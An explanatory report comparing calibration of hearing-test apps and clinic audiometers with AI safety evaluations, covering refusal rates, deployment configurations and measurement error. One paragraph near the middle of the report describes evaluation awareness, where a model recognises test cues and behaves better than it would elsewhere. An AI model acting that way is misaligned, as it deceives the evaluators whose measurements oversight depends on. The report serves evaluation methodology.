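# Laboratory calibration and consumer hardware: what hearing apps show about AI safety tests and the systems people actually use

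## What a hearing test and an AI safety evaluation measure

Pure-tone audiometry is the standard test of how well a person hears. A tester plays single tones through earphones and notes the quietest level at which the listener detects each one. Clinics do this with calibrated earphones in a quiet room. Phone apps now attempt the same test with whatever earphones the owner has. Their potential audience is large, since the World Health Organization (WHO) projects that nearly 2.5 billion people will have some degree of hearing loss by 2050 (*Deafness and hearing loss*, 2026).

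An AI safety evaluation tests a language model, a program that writes text in answer to a request. The tester sends the model a fixed set of requests, or prompts, and counts how many of the answers are unsafe. Developers run these tests in one set-up, but the public then uses the same model in many others, such as on different chips, in compressed form, or inside other companies' software.

Someone might decide whether to see a doctor based on a phone app that reports a hearing loss of 30 dB HL, but the phone may play tones louder than the app assumes. Similarly, a company might build a customer-service chatbot on a model because its model card, the document in which a developer describes a new model, gives a refusal rate of 95% on harmful requests. The company may then run a compressed copy of the model under its own instructions. Both the person and the company are relying on a number under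 conditions that nobody checked, and how far they can rely on it depends on how it was measured.

### From tones to a threshold

dB HL stands for decibels of hearing level. According to NIDCD, the US government's institute for deafness research, zero on this scale is the average hearing level of normal young adults at each frequency. Decibels are logarithmic, and every 10 dB increase multiplies a sound's power by ten. To hear a tone, someone with a 30 dB HL loss therefore needs it to be a thousand times as powerful as a typical young adult with normal hearing does.

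The British Society of Audiology's *Pure-tone air-conduction and bone-conduction threshold audiometry with and without masking* (2018) sets out the procedure. The tester starts with the better ear and a clearly audible tone at 1000 Hz, such as one at 40 dB HL. Each time the listener presses the button, the tester lowers the level by 10 dB, until there is no response. The tester then raises the level in 5 dB steps until the listener responds, lowers it by 10 dB, and repeats the ascent. The hearing threshold is the lowest level at which the listener responds on at least half of the ascents, with a minimum of two responses.

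A listener with a threshold of 30 dB HL might respond to a tone at 40 and 30 but miss it at 20. The tester then raises the level in steps of 5, and the listener misses the tone at 25 and responds at 30. The tester drops back to 20 and repeats the ascent. The listener misses 20 and 25 again, and a second response at 30 establishes the threshold for this frequency.

The tester varies the length of the tones and the gaps between them so that the listener cannot predict when the next tone will come. Listeners sometimes press the button when there is no tone, and sometimes miss tones they can probably hear. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association's *Guidelines for Manual Pure-Tone Threshold Audiometry* (2005) treats both as ordinary hazards of the test. After 1000 Hz, the tester moves on to 2000, 4000, 8000, 500 and 250 Hz, and then repeats 1000 Hz in the first ear only. If the two results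 at 1000 Hz differ by more than 5 dB, the tester has to find out why.

The thresholds go on an audiogram, a graph of hearing level against frequency. The British form also has spaces for the audiometer's type and serial number, the type of earphone and the date of the last calibration. Those details matter because different earphones turn the same electrical signal into different amounts of sound. ASHA therefore advises against swapping earphones between audiometers without recalibration.

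Clinicians often summarize an audiogram as one number. Olusanya, Davis and Hoffman (2019), in *Hearing loss grades and the International classification of functioning, disability and health*, average the thresholds at 500, 1000, 2000 and 4000 Hz in the better ear. Thresholds of 20, 25, 30 and 45 dB HL average 30, which is mild hearing loss under their recommended grades (20 to just under 35). The average doesn't show the much poorer hearing at 4000 Hz. Even when measured in a clinic rather than on a phone, it also leaves out much about everyday hearing. The British Society of Audiology warns that detecting tones through earphones in a quiet place is not in itself a reliable indicator of hearing disability.

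### Screening and diagnosis

A screening test shows only whether someone needs a closer look. In ASHA's *Adult Hearing Screening*, the listener passes by responding to tones at 25 dB HL at 1000, 2000 and 4000 Hz in both ears. One missed tone leads to a referral for a full assessment. WHO's app, WHOears, also gives only a pass or a referral, and WHO states that it is not a diagnostic tool. Diagnosis requires the whole set of thresholds and a professional to interpret the results. It usually also includes tones played through a vibrator on the skull, which help locate the fault in the ear. An app that reports "30 dB HL" falls between screening and diagnosis, because it gives its result in the unit of a diagnostic test but often uses equipment that would not be acceptable for one.

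Three measures describe how well a screening test sorts people. Sensitivity is the share of people with hearing loss whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without hearing loss whom it clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have hearing loss, which is what someone using a hearing app wants to know.

Predictive value depends on who takes the test. Masalski, Grysiński and Kręcicki (2018), in *Hearing Tests Based on Biologically Calibrated Mobile Devices*, put one phone app at 98% sensitivity and 79% specificity. Give a test with those figures to 1,000 people of whom 100 have a loss. It flags 98 of the 100, and also 189 of the 900 others, so only 34% of the people it flags have a loss. If half of the 1,000 have a loss, the figure rises to 82%. Neither the app nor the phone has changed. (A pass is much more informative in the first group: of the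 713 people the test clears, 711 are fine, a negative predictive value of 99.7%.)

### From prompts to a refusal rate

AI testers have nothing as settled as the rule of 10 dB down and 5 dB up. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which invites comments on a draft guide, the US standards agency NIST wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In most evaluations, though, the tester collects prompts, chooses a configuration in which to run the model, gathers the responses, scores them and calculates a rate.

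*Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) compares 11 recent models and documents its methods well. The researchers ran every model on their own installation from the published files, with no filters and no system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's words). They fixed the sampling settings, including a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. Another model, acting as judge, then checked each response against a list of criteria for that prompt. The unsafe rate is the share of responses that trigger at least one safety criterion with no exemption applying.

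Scoring a model's response takes more judgement than recording a button press. A model may apologise, decline, and then supply the dangerous instructions anyway. Under the judge's instructions in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a response counts as a refusal only if the model declines and withholds the content. Harmful and harmless prompts are treated separately, and refusing a harmless one counts as an error. The harmless prompts are essential because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the harmful ones.

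When harmful requests are rare, most of a model's refusals can be false alarms, as in screening for a rare condition. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, and one request in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 100,000 requests it refuses 95 harmful and 1,998 harmless ones. Fewer than 5% of its refusals stop a harmful request. On a test set where half the prompts are harmful, that figure would be about 98%.

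### The deployment stack

Between a model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, and the person reading its answer lies a deployment stack. Each layer offers choices.

| Layer | Example of a choice |
|---|---|
| Hardware | The make of chip that runs the model |
| Serving software | A program that processes several users' requests in one batch |
| Precision | Quantisation: storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory |
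| Instructions | A system prompt that tells the model to refuse illegal requests |
| Filters | A second model that blocks a dangerous request before the main model receives it |
| Tools | A scaffold, software that calls the model repeatedly and lets it search the web |
| Interface | A chat window that cuts off answers at a set length |

A configuration is one choice for every layer. Sampling settings such as temperature count as part of the serving software. The served system is the model and configuration that answer a given user at a given time. A company that buys access to a model usually has its software send requests to an address called an endpoint, and may know little about the layers behind it.

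Researchers can be in the same position. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports tests of two models run through the hosting company Together. The experimenters recorded the temperature and maximum answer length, but they left several other sampling settings at the host's defaults and kept no record of the exact model revision, quantisation or hardware. Their software also added a short directive to one model's system prompt, even in the condition without a safety prompt. They disclosed all of this, which is more than many researchers do, but their record is still incomplete, like an audiogram that doesn't state the earphone type.

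*KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), which presents a set of safety prompts in Kazakh, recommends reporting refusal rates together with the system prompt, the sampling and safety settings, and the method of classifying refusals. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators also record the host and whatever they know of its set-up, because different hosts may serve the same model "with materially different capabilities". However, the guidance deals mainly with capability tests and excludes refusal testing.

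### Offsets, noise and fair comparisons

A device offset is a constant difference between the level an app calls for and the level the earphone delivers. Random error is the variation between repeated measurements under the same conditions. Counting the offset as positive when the device plays too loud, the two combine like this:

reported threshold = true threshold − device offset + random error

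A listener with a true threshold of 30 dB HL, tested on a phone that plays 10 dB too loud, might get results of 15, 20, 25 and 20 dB HL. Their average is 20, and the average of a hundred more tests would also be close to 20. Averaging *n* independent measurements divides the random error by the square root of *n*, so four tests halve it, but averaging does not reduce the 10 dB offset. In a screening test, the same phone would play the 25 dB HL tone at 35, and the listener would pass every time.

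Repeating a test on the same phone cannot reveal the fault either. Masalski and colleagues had participants take the headphones off, put them back on and repeat the test. The average change was only 0.1 dB, but any offset in the phone would have affected both results equally and cancelled out when they were compared.

Refusal tests have their own random error, because a model may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that asking only once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. Refusal tests can also have a systematic error, like the device offset in a hearing test. If a judge model mistakes harmful answers for refusals in 3% of all responses, the reported refusal rate is 3 percentage points (pp) too high, however many prompts the tester adds.

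To find an offset, testers need to compare the same people, or the same prompts, under both conditions. For example, three listeners might have thresholds of 10, 35 and 60 dB HL in the clinic and 5, 30 and 55 dB HL on a phone. Their hearing differs widely, but the phone reads 5 dB low for each of them. Testing three people on the phone and three different people in the clinic would not have revealed that consistent offset.

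The same goes for models. If configurations A and B receive the same 1,000 prompts, and A refuses 950 while B refuses 940, the gap is 1 percentage point (pp). Matching the answers prompt by prompt might show that A alone refused 30 prompts and B alone refused 20, so the configurations differed on 50 prompts although their totals differed by only 10. Pairing also narrows the 95% confidence interval for the gap, which runs from about −0.4 to 2.4 pp, compared with about −1 to 3 pp for two separate sets of 1,000 prompts.

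Testers should choose an equivalence margin beforehand, which is the largest difference they will treat as unimportant. With a margin of 2 pp, the comparison above doesn't establish equivalence, because the interval reaches 2.4, or a difference, because the interval includes zero. "We found no significant difference" is therefore a weak statement, and a small test can easily produce that result. With 4,000 prompts and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.3 to 1.7 pp. B would then be measurably worse than A but still equivalent within the agreed margin.

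### Instrument and object

Despite these similarities, a hearing test differs from an AI safety evaluation in one respect, which is that the phone is only the measuring instrument. The listener's true hearing threshold is the same whichever phone plays the tones, even if the readings are wrong. An audiologist who learns that a phone plays tones 5 dB too loud can therefore find the true threshold by adding 5 dB to each reading.

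A deployment stack is part of the system whose safety is in question. Suppose quantisation lowers a model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 90%. Users of the quantised model then have a system that answers one harmful request in ten, and adding 5 percentage points back to the score would describe a system they do not have. The drop is a real change in behaviour, so the only remedies are to change the system or report the lower figure.

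A model's weights produce no text until hardware and software run them at some temperature and precision, so even a test without filters or a system prompt measures one configuration among others, not a neutral baseline for the rest. *Beyond Binary Labels* left out both so that it could attribute the results to the model itself, which roughly treats the weights as the real object and everything else as packaging. This is a sensible way to compare models, but the results provide little evidence about a product that does have filters.

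Audiology has a close parallel in the hearing aid. The British Society of Audiology has testers remove hearing aids before they start, since the aim is to measure the ear. To find out how well a patient follows a conversation with the aids in, testers have to leave them in, and the aids become part of what they are measuring. By contrast, the prompts, the judge and the logging software in an AI evaluation are purely measuring instruments, and testers can and should correct for errors in them.

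A safety evaluation can also change the behavior it measures. A model that picks up cues of a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, and its recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. By contrast, a listener who knows about a hearing test can fake deafness but cannot hear an inaudible tone by trying harder.

### What it means to certify

In this report, to certify means to make a claim about stated conditions, with a stated error. A hearing app's certificate might say that 90% of thresholds fall within 10 dB of the clinic's when the test is run on one phone model with its bundled earphones, in a room below a given noise level. An AI system's might say that one configuration refuses 95% of prompts of a given kind, as scored by a named judge, plus or minus 1.4 percentage points (the sampling error for 1,000 prompts). "This person hears normally" and "this model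 is safe" are not certificates in this sense because they include neither conditions nor an error.

Applying a laboratory result in the field requires evidence that the change in conditions alters the result by less than the equivalence margin. Testing in the field requires a limit on the error of the field equipment. An app used with unknown earphones has no such limit, and testing a million users does not provide one. A test through an endpoint with an unrecorded configuration can still certify how that endpoint answered those prompts on those days. Whether it would answer the same way a week later depends on what the host changes in the meantime.

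## Standards: what calibration in a clinic fixes and what it leaves uncertain

A clinic can limit the error of its equipment because a chain of measurements links its earphones to a national laboratory. The chain runs from a microphone whose sensitivity the laboratory has measured directly to the clinic's audiometer, which produces the test tones. Phones leave the factory without such a chain, so developers compare hearing apps with clinics. Clinics also make errors, most of which arise after the chain ends, between the earphone and the patient's response.

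### From the reference microphone to the earphone

Calibration starts with measuring a microphone's sensitivity, the voltage it produces for a given sound pressure, without relying on an already calibrated microphone. National laboratories test three microphones in pairs, using one of each pair as a loudspeaker. Each test gives the product of the pair's sensitivities. If the three sensitivities are M₁, M₂ and M₃, and the products are *a* = M₁M₂, *b* = M₁M₃ and *c* = M₂M₃, then M₁ is the square root of *ab*/*c*, and the other two can be calculated the same way.

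*Improving Accuracy and Reliability of Hearing Tests* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps from the laboratory's reference microphone to the clinic. The laboratory uses the reference microphone to calibrate working microphones, which it then uses to calibrate an ear simulator. The simulator is a cavity with a microphone inside, and it loads an earphone roughly as an average ear would. A technician places the audiometer's earphone on the simulator, presses it down with a force of 4.5 newtons (the weight of about 460 grams), and compares the measured level with the one on the dial.

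Each step adds a little uncertainty. In the worked example from Cho and colleagues, the uncertainty at 95% confidence is 0.1 to 0.2 dB for the simulator. For the audiometer's output, it is 0.5 dB up to 4000 Hz and 1.1 dB above that. The vibrator for bone-conduction tests is harder to calibrate, with an uncertainty of 1.3 to 2.6 dB, because the reading depends heavily on how firmly and evenly the vibrator presses on the measuring device.

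All these figures describe sound in a simulator. In the clinic, a headband replaces the standard weight, and real ears differ in size and shape. A routine test does not measure the sound level at the patient's eardrum.

### Where the scale puts zero

Microphones measure sound in dB SPL, decibels of sound pressure level, where zero is a fixed pressure of 20 micropascals. On the dB HL scale, zero follows normal hearing instead. Because the ear is less sensitive to some frequencies than to others, 0 dB HL corresponds to a different pressure at each one. That pressure is the reference equivalent threshold sound pressure level, or RETSPL, and converting between the scales is simple addition:

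dB SPL = dB HL + RETSPL

The sound levels that define 0 dB HL come from ISO 389 internationally and ANSI S3.6 in the United States. The University of Manchester page *Calibration print* explains that they depend on the earphone, the type of signal and the device that measures the output. For the TDH-39, a long-established earphone that rests on the outer ear, the American standard sets 0 dB HL at 45 dB SPL at 125 Hz, 11.5 at 500 Hz, 7 at 1000 Hz, 9.5 at 4000 Hz and 15.5 at 6000 Hz. To play a tone at 30 dB HL, the audiometer therefore has to produce 37 dB SPL at 1000 Hz but 75 dB SPL at 125 Hz.

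Reference values differ between earphones. At low frequencies, the value for the TDH-39 is about 15 dB higher than for the HDA-200, whose cushions surround the ear. Sanchez-Lopez attributes this to leakage in *Differences between RETSPLs for different transducers*. An earphone seals well against a measuring device but lets low-pitched sound escape from a real head. The device therefore registers more sound than the listener receives, and the reference value must be higher to compensate.

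In its standard for earphones like the TDH-39, ISO (2017) notes that different earphones would not need separate values if a simulator copied the average ear exactly. The TDH-39 has its own values partly because technicians calibrate it on an older device, the acoustic coupler. *Variation of young normal hearing thresholds* (Lawton, 2004) describes the coupler as a simple cavity of arbitrary shape and volume. International standards specify the coupler only for the TDH-39 and one other earphone, and the ear simulator for the rest.

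The sound level defined as 0 dB HL has also changed. The American standard of 1951 set it at 16.5 dB SPL at 1000 Hz, and the 1969 standard set it 10 dB lower. A person who could just hear a 1000 Hz tone at 16.5 dB SPL went from 0 to 10 dB HL with no change in hearing.

No audiometer matches the reference values exactly, so IEC 60645-1, the international standard for the instruments, sets tolerances. In the 2001 edition, an audiometer's output may be off by up to 3 dB either way at frequencies up to 4000 Hz and by up to 5 dB at higher frequencies. Two compliant audiometers can therefore differ by up to 6 dB at 1000 Hz and 10 dB at 6000 Hz. The current edition, IEC's *Electroacoustics* (2017), also limits the uncertainty of the measurements that technicians use to check compliance.

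### Noise in the test room

Noise at frequencies near a test tone makes the tone harder to detect, an effect called masking, so the listener responds only when the tone is louder and the measured threshold rises. This affects faint tones most. If a room's noise hides everything below 15 dB HL, a listener with excellent hearing appears to have a threshold of 15, while someone with a threshold of 50 still gets the right result. Noise therefore makes a screening test more likely to produce false alarms, whereas a phone that plays too loud makes it more likely to miss hearing loss.

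*Maximum Permissible Ambient Noise Levels for Audiometric Test Rooms* (1999), from the American standards body ANSI, sets noise limits to keep masking below 2 dB for a tone at the reference threshold. The limits depend on how much noise the earphones block. *Audiometric Tests without Booths*, a 2021 review, lists them for earphones that rest on the ear and for insert earphones, which plug the ear canal. The last column gives the limits in the US rule for workplace hearing tests, as J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, reproduces them.

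| Frequency band | Earphones on the ear | Insert earphones | US workplace rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Hz | 21 dB SPL | 50 dB SPL | 40 dB SPL |
| 1000 Hz | 26 dB SPL | 47 dB SPL | 40 dB SPL |
| 4000 Hz | 37 dB SPL | 50 dB SPL | 57 dB SPL |

Earphones block little low-frequency noise. *Hearing screening for school children* cites measurements in which the TDH-39 blocked only 7 dB of noise at 500 Hz, or 15 dB when mounted inside a noise-excluding cup. A test with uncovered ears, such as one through a loudspeaker, would need a room about 7 dB quieter at that frequency than a test using the earphone without the cup. The workplace rule allows 19 dB more noise at 500 Hz than the clinical limit for the same kind of earphone, so room noise may explain some workers' poor results at low frequencies.

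Clinics don't always meet the noise limits either. Frank and Williams (1993), in *Ambient noise levels in audiometric test rooms*, measured 136 rooms for diagnostic testing against the American standard of the time. Only 68 were quiet enough to test covered ears over the full range from 125 to 8000 Hz. For tests that start at 500 Hz, 112 were quiet enough, since low-frequency noise is the hardest to keep out. These measurements are more than thirty years old, and rooms may have improved since.

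### The errors in a single threshold

The equation for device offset and random error given earlier needs two more terms, one for noise and one for the fit of the earphones:

measured threshold = true threshold − device offset + masking + placement error + response error

As before, the device offset is positive when the audiometer plays too loud. Placement error is positive when a poor fit reduces the sound that reaches the eardrum. Suppose a listener's true threshold is 20 dB HL. The audiometer plays 2 dB too loud, which lowers the measured threshold by the same amount. Noise that masks the tone raises it by 1 dB, a badly placed earphone by 4 dB, and a moment's inattention by 2 dB. The measured threshold is therefore 20 − 2 + 1 + 4 + 2 = 25 dB HL.

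An annex to ISO 8253-1, the international standard for the test procedure, gives a fuller version of this model. Standards Australia's *Acoustics — Audiometric test methods* (2019) adopts the standard, and its contents list shows separate terms for the equipment, the earphones and their fit, the surroundings, the masking noise that testers sometimes play into the other ear, the tester's experience and the listener's responses. Testers estimate the likely size of each error, square the estimates, add them and take the square root of the total. Doubling the result gives the expanded uncertainty, a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

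Sørensen, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *AMTAS™ and user-operated smartphone research application audiometry*, used this method to calculate an expanded uncertainty of 9 dB up to 4000 Hz and 13 dB above, counting only the threshold determination, the equipment and the fit of the earphones. The standard's own example comes to 10 to 14 dB for tones through earphones, according to Cho and colleagues, who consider this large for a test with results in steps of 5 dB. The part due to the listener, they also point out, is a generous approximation based on experience, so the total depends partly on a judgement about how much people's responses vary.

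Better calibration would barely reduce the uncertainty in a hearing threshold measured in a clinic. If every device offset within the permitted ±3 dB is equally likely, the equipment contributes a standard deviation of about 1.7 dB. Removing that completely would lower the 9 dB uncertainty from Sørensen and colleagues to about 8.3 dB. A reading of 30 dB HL at one frequency would still be compatible with a true threshold anywhere from about 22 to 38 dB HL.

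Repeat tests give a more direct measure of random error. In *Self-Test Web-Based Pure-Tone Audiometry*, Masalski and Kręcicki (2013) collected results from three studies published between 1948 and 1999 and chose 6 dB as the standard deviation of the difference between two clinical tests. They divided 6 dB by the square root of two, because both tests contribute error to the difference, and got about 4.25 dB for a single test.

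Sørensen and colleagues note that clinicians usually accept a change of up to 10 dB between two tests. If the differences between tests follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 dB, about one threshold in ten will change by more than that by chance. An audiogram with six frequencies in each ear has twelve thresholds, so a patient who repeats the whole test should expect about one change that looks significant even if their hearing is the same.

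Random error also affects estimates of how much normal hearing varies. In a sample of 60 healthy young ears that Lawton reproduces, thresholds at 1000 Hz had a standard deviation of 4.9 dB. Each measurement has a random error of about 4 dB, so much of that spread may come from the test rather than the ears.

The four errors differ in how a clinic could discover them:

| Error | Size under good clinical conditions | How to detect it |
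|---|---|---|
| Device offset | Up to 3 dB either way to 4000 Hz, 5 dB above | Measure the earphone's output |
| Masking | Under 2 dB for a tone at 0 dB HL | Measure the noise in the room |
| Placement error | Varies with the fit, and tends to be worst at high frequencies | Refit the earphones and test again |
| Response error | About 4 dB (standard deviation), probably including some placement error | Test again |

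Repeating a hearing test does not remove the error caused by steady noise or a device offset. Detecting either one takes a separate instrument, so a clinic has an advantage over someone at home with a phone if it uses one.

### Faulty audiometers and badly placed earphones

Many clinics apparently don't keep their audiometers within tolerance. Of 211 clinical audiometers used for periodic health examinations, 56 had a left earphone outside the American tolerance for at least one frequency, and 54 had a right earphone outside it, about a quarter on each side. Sixteen were so far out that they needed an exhaustive calibration.

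Routine checks can miss faults of this size. Under the US workplace rules, as summarized in 1999 by CAOHC, the accreditation council for workplace hearing testers, a tester had to order an acoustic calibration if the routine output check was off by 10 dB or more. An audiometer that played 9 dB too quietly, three times the tolerance for most frequencies, could therefore stay in use until its annual calibration.

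The calibration chain is often incomplete. Cho and colleagues found only three national laboratories with a registered capability to calibrate audiometers, and five for ear simulators. In most countries the manufacturer handles calibration as part of maintenance, without outside certification, and the clinic gets no report of the uncertainty. The sub-decibel figures in the paper's worked example show what a good laboratory can achieve, but many clinics have no way to tell whether their equipment comes close.

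A recent calibration certificate doesn't guarantee the right level at the ear either. In *Variation in tone presentation by pure tone audiometers*, Barlow, Davison and Ashmore tested four freshly calibrated audiometers, costing from £995 to £4,500, by putting their headphones on a dummy head with microphones in its ears. A qualified tester did three runs per audiometer, refitting the headphones between runs. Readings for what should have been the same tone differed by up to 5 dB at 4000 Hz, about 11 dB at 500 Hz and 21 dB at 6000 Hz.

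They then tested 13 volunteers with three of the audiometers over three weeks, always with the same tester. Results for the same ear varied by 5 dB on average at 1000 Hz and by 11 dB at 6000 Hz. The largest discrepancy was 35 dB, enough to make normal hearing look like a moderate loss.

Barlow and colleagues mainly blame headphone placement. At high frequencies a small shift can partly block the ear canal, and headbands press harder on some heads than on others. The explanation is plausible, but their range pools four instruments, two ears and several fittings, so it can't show how much each contributed. With 13 volunteers, the 35 dB discrepancy is also better evidence that such large discrepancies can occur than of how common they are. Still, an inattentive listener can't explain the variation on the dummy head, which at 6000 Hz was twice what the tolerance permits.

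### The disputed loss at 6000 Hz

The errors described so far affect a particular machine, room or fitting. An error in the reference value itself would affect every clinic that follows the standard, and the reference value for the TDH-39 earphone may be wrong.

The 60 healthy ears in Lawton's example belonged to 30 people aged 18 to 26, whose thresholds should have averaged 0 dB HL. They took the test on TDH-39 earphones calibrated with the coupler. Their average thresholds were within 2 dB of zero up to 4000 Hz, but the average at 6000 Hz was 8.9 dB HL. Lawton calls this a "phantom" hearing loss and attributes it to a reference value that is too low. An audiometer set to that value plays the tone more softly than its labelled level, so even a healthy listener needs a higher setting to hear it.

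Lawton also reports results from 162 healthy young ears tested with the same type of earphone, this time calibrated on the ear simulator to the values for other earphones. Their average at 6000 Hz was only 2.4 dB HL. These were different people, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but the lower average is what one would expect if the fault lay in the combination of earphone, coupler and reference value. The earphone's error at 6000 Hz was consistent. Lawton tested whether the TDH-39 gave more scattered results than other earphones, and found less scatter at eight of nine frequencies.

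A few decibels at 6000 Hz can decide a compensation claim. Loud noise tends to damage hearing most between 3000 and 6000 Hz, which leaves a notch in the audiogram. The guidelines that British courts most often see require a notch of at least 10 dB, and they recommend subtracting 6 dB from the threshold at 6000 Hz if the tester used TDH-39 earphones. A worker with thresholds of 10 dB HL at 1000 and 2000 Hz, 20 at 6000 Hz and 10 at 8000 Hz has a notch 10 dB deep, which is just enough. The correction reduces it to 4 dB, and the worker no longer has the required evidence of noise damage.

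Moore, Lowe and Cox (2022), in *Guidelines for Diagnosing and Quantifying Noise-Induced Hearing Loss*, recommend dropping the correction. They argue that the coupler used in most countries doesn't produce the false loss, and that recent evidence counts against the correction in the UK too. They wrote the paper because, in their experience, the existing criteria deny compensation to many people with noise damage, particularly former soldiers. Both sides therefore have a stake in the answer, though that doesn't make Moore, Lowe and Cox wrong about the coupler.

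The two positions conflict, since Lawton found the notch in all the samples tested with the TDH-39 and the coupler. Barlow and colleagues offer a third possibility, that some of the excess at 6000 Hz comes from how headphones sit on the ear. For an individual audiogram, it would help to know which device and reference values the technician used. Knowing only the earphone model isn't enough to decide whether to subtract a correction, because correcting every audiogram will hide real damage in some people and correcting none will show a loss that others don't have.

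Comparing clinics could not have exposed this error, because two clinics with the same earphones, couplers and reference values would find the same false notch and take their agreement as confirmation. The same could happen in AI safety testing if every laboratory used the same judge model. The model's mistakes would affect every laboratory's refusal rates, so comparing those rates would not reveal them.

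### Comparable results and everyday hearing

The standards give clinics a common scale. If a patient has a threshold of 30 dB HL in one city and 45 dB HL in another a year later, and both clinics keep their audiometers within tolerance, the patient's hearing has probably got worse. A change from 30 to 35 means very little. Without shared reference values, clinicians could draw neither conclusion, because the earphones might account for some or all of the difference.

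The scale covers only the detection of tones. Moore and colleagues cite growing evidence that noise can harm hearing in ways an audiogram doesn't show. The effect of a loss also depends on its cause. If a blockage in the outer or middle ear only makes sounds quieter, the listener can follow speech in a noisy room about as well as anyone else once the sound is loud enough. Someone with inner-ear damage often needs the voice to be louder relative to the background. These two people can have identical thresholds through earphones, and better calibration would not show which of them will have more trouble following speech in a crowded restaurant.

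## Measurements of phones and earphones, and ways to correct for them

A hearing app controls the digital signal it sends to the phone, but not the sound that comes out, which also depends on the phone's electronics and the earphone. To report thresholds in dB HL, the app needs the reference sound level for the phone and earphone in use, which is the signal strength that produces 0 dB HL at each frequency.

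### Phones calibrated by their users

Masalski, Kipiński and colleagues (2016), in *Hearing Tests on Mobile Devices*, gathered reference levels through an Android app called Hearing Test. If the app had no values for a phone model, calibration required a person aged 18 to 35 with normal hearing, a quiet room and the earphones supplied with the phone. The app then used a method called Békésy audiometry, playing a pulsing tone that rose from 125 Hz to 16 kHz over seven minutes. The tone grew quieter while the listener held down a button and louder after they let go, so its volume moved up and down around the quietest level they could hear.

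The middle of the zigzag is the signal level the listener can just hear, and subtracting the listener's threshold in dB HL from it gives the reference level. Home users had no audiogram, so the researchers subtracted the typical threshold for their age group in a published survey, which was 3.2 dB HL at 1000 Hz. They also calibrated phones in a sound booth under an audiologist's supervision, where they could subtract each listener's measured threshold. They collected data on 8,620 devices with bundled earphones, 8,541 from homes and 79 from the booth.

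Only ten models had enough calibrations from both home and booth to compare. Their home reference levels averaged 1.50 dB higher than their booth levels, with a standard deviation of 4.42 dB. A reference level that is too high makes the app play too loud, which hides hearing loss. One Samsung model's level was 5.8 dB higher at home, and one Sony model's was 3.7 dB lower. About 7% of the comparisons by model and frequency were statistically significant, little more than expected by chance. But the researchers chose their sample sizes to detect a 15 dB difference in a single model, so this result is weak evidence against errors of 5 dB.

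The result also depends on how the researchers averaged their data. A noisy room, an unnoticed hearing loss, a damaged earphone or a phone left lying on a table all push a home calibration upwards, and very little pushes it down. The researchers therefore used the most common value for each model instead of the median. With the median, the gap between home and booth would have been 5.39 dB instead of 1.50 dB. They treat the smaller gap as proof that they chose the right average, so it is not a fully independent check on home calibration.

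Reference levels differed significantly between models, particularly those from different manufacturers, so a single setting for all Android phones would not work. The calibration may also have transferred an error from the clinic's booth audiometer to the phones, if its TDH-39 headphones show a false hearing loss at 6000 Hz, as Lawton argues.

### Separating the phones from the listeners

Two phones of the same model can get different reference levels because the phones differ or because the measurements of their owners were imprecise. In the booth, the differences between phones of one model had a standard deviation of 9.09 dB. Dividing by the square root of two gives 6.43 dB for a single phone. Masalski and colleagues then removed the part of this variation that came from the listeners.

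They had calibrated each phone twice, and the differences between the two attempts implied an error of 3.27 dB in a single calibration. For the error in the listener's audiogram they took 3.80 dB, based on earlier research. Independent errors add as squares, so they can be subtracted as squares:

device variation = √(6.43² − 3.80² − 3.27²) = 4.03 dB

If the offsets follow a bell curve, about two thirds of phones are within 4 dB of their model's average, and one in twenty is off by more than 8 dB.

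The published 95% confidence interval for this figure, 3.93 to 4.11 dB, looks too narrow. The 6.43 has its own interval, 6.13 to 6.75, and varying it across that range alone gives answers between about 3.5 and 4.5 dB. The figure probably also includes some variation between ears, because most phones in the booth were tested with a different listener, usually the owner, and the same earphone can deliver different levels to differently shaped ears. Wear may contribute too, since some earphones were new and others had been used for a long time.

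### Repeated tests on one phone

An app that refers anyone whose result is above 25 dB HL should pass a listener whose true threshold is 20 dB HL. It will wrongly refer that listener if an error raises the result by more than 5 dB. If response error has a standard deviation of 5 dB, the probability of this is about 16%. If the phone also has an unknown offset with a standard deviation of 4.03 dB, the combined standard deviation is √(5² + 4.03²), or 6.42 dB, and the probability rises to about 22%.

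Averaging nine tests divides the response error by three but leaves the offset as it was.

| Tests averaged | Wrong referrals, no device variation | Wrong referrals, one uncalibrated phone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 22% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 13% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 11% |

The last column is an average over many phones. On a single inaccurate phone, repeating the test can make a wrong referral more likely. A phone that plays 6 dB too quietly gives this listener an average reading of 26, so a single test leads to a wrong referral 58% of the time, and the average of nine tests does so 73% of the time. Running the nine tests on nine different phones of the same model would reduce the probability to about 1%, provided the model's average reference level is right.

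### Substituted earphones and volume settings

The 4.03 dB applies to people who use the earphones that came with the phone. Other earphones can cause much larger errors. In *Development and Pilot Testing of Smartphone-Based Hearing Test Application*, Patel, Thibodeau and colleagues (2021) had no reference values for the Sennheiser earphones they used with their iPhone app, so they started with published values for Apple's EarPods. Among five listeners tested before and after correction, the average error at the worst frequency was 14 dB with the EarPods values and 5.5 dB after the researchers adjusted the values to match a clinical audiometer.

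Their adjustments show that the first version of the app played tones about 15 dB too loud at 500 Hz and 7 dB too quiet at 4000 Hz. For someone with a threshold of 20 dB HL at both frequencies, the app would have reported 5 dB HL at 500 Hz and 27 dB HL at 4000 Hz. The earphones alone would have produced this slope, which looks like the high-frequency hearing loss that comes with age.

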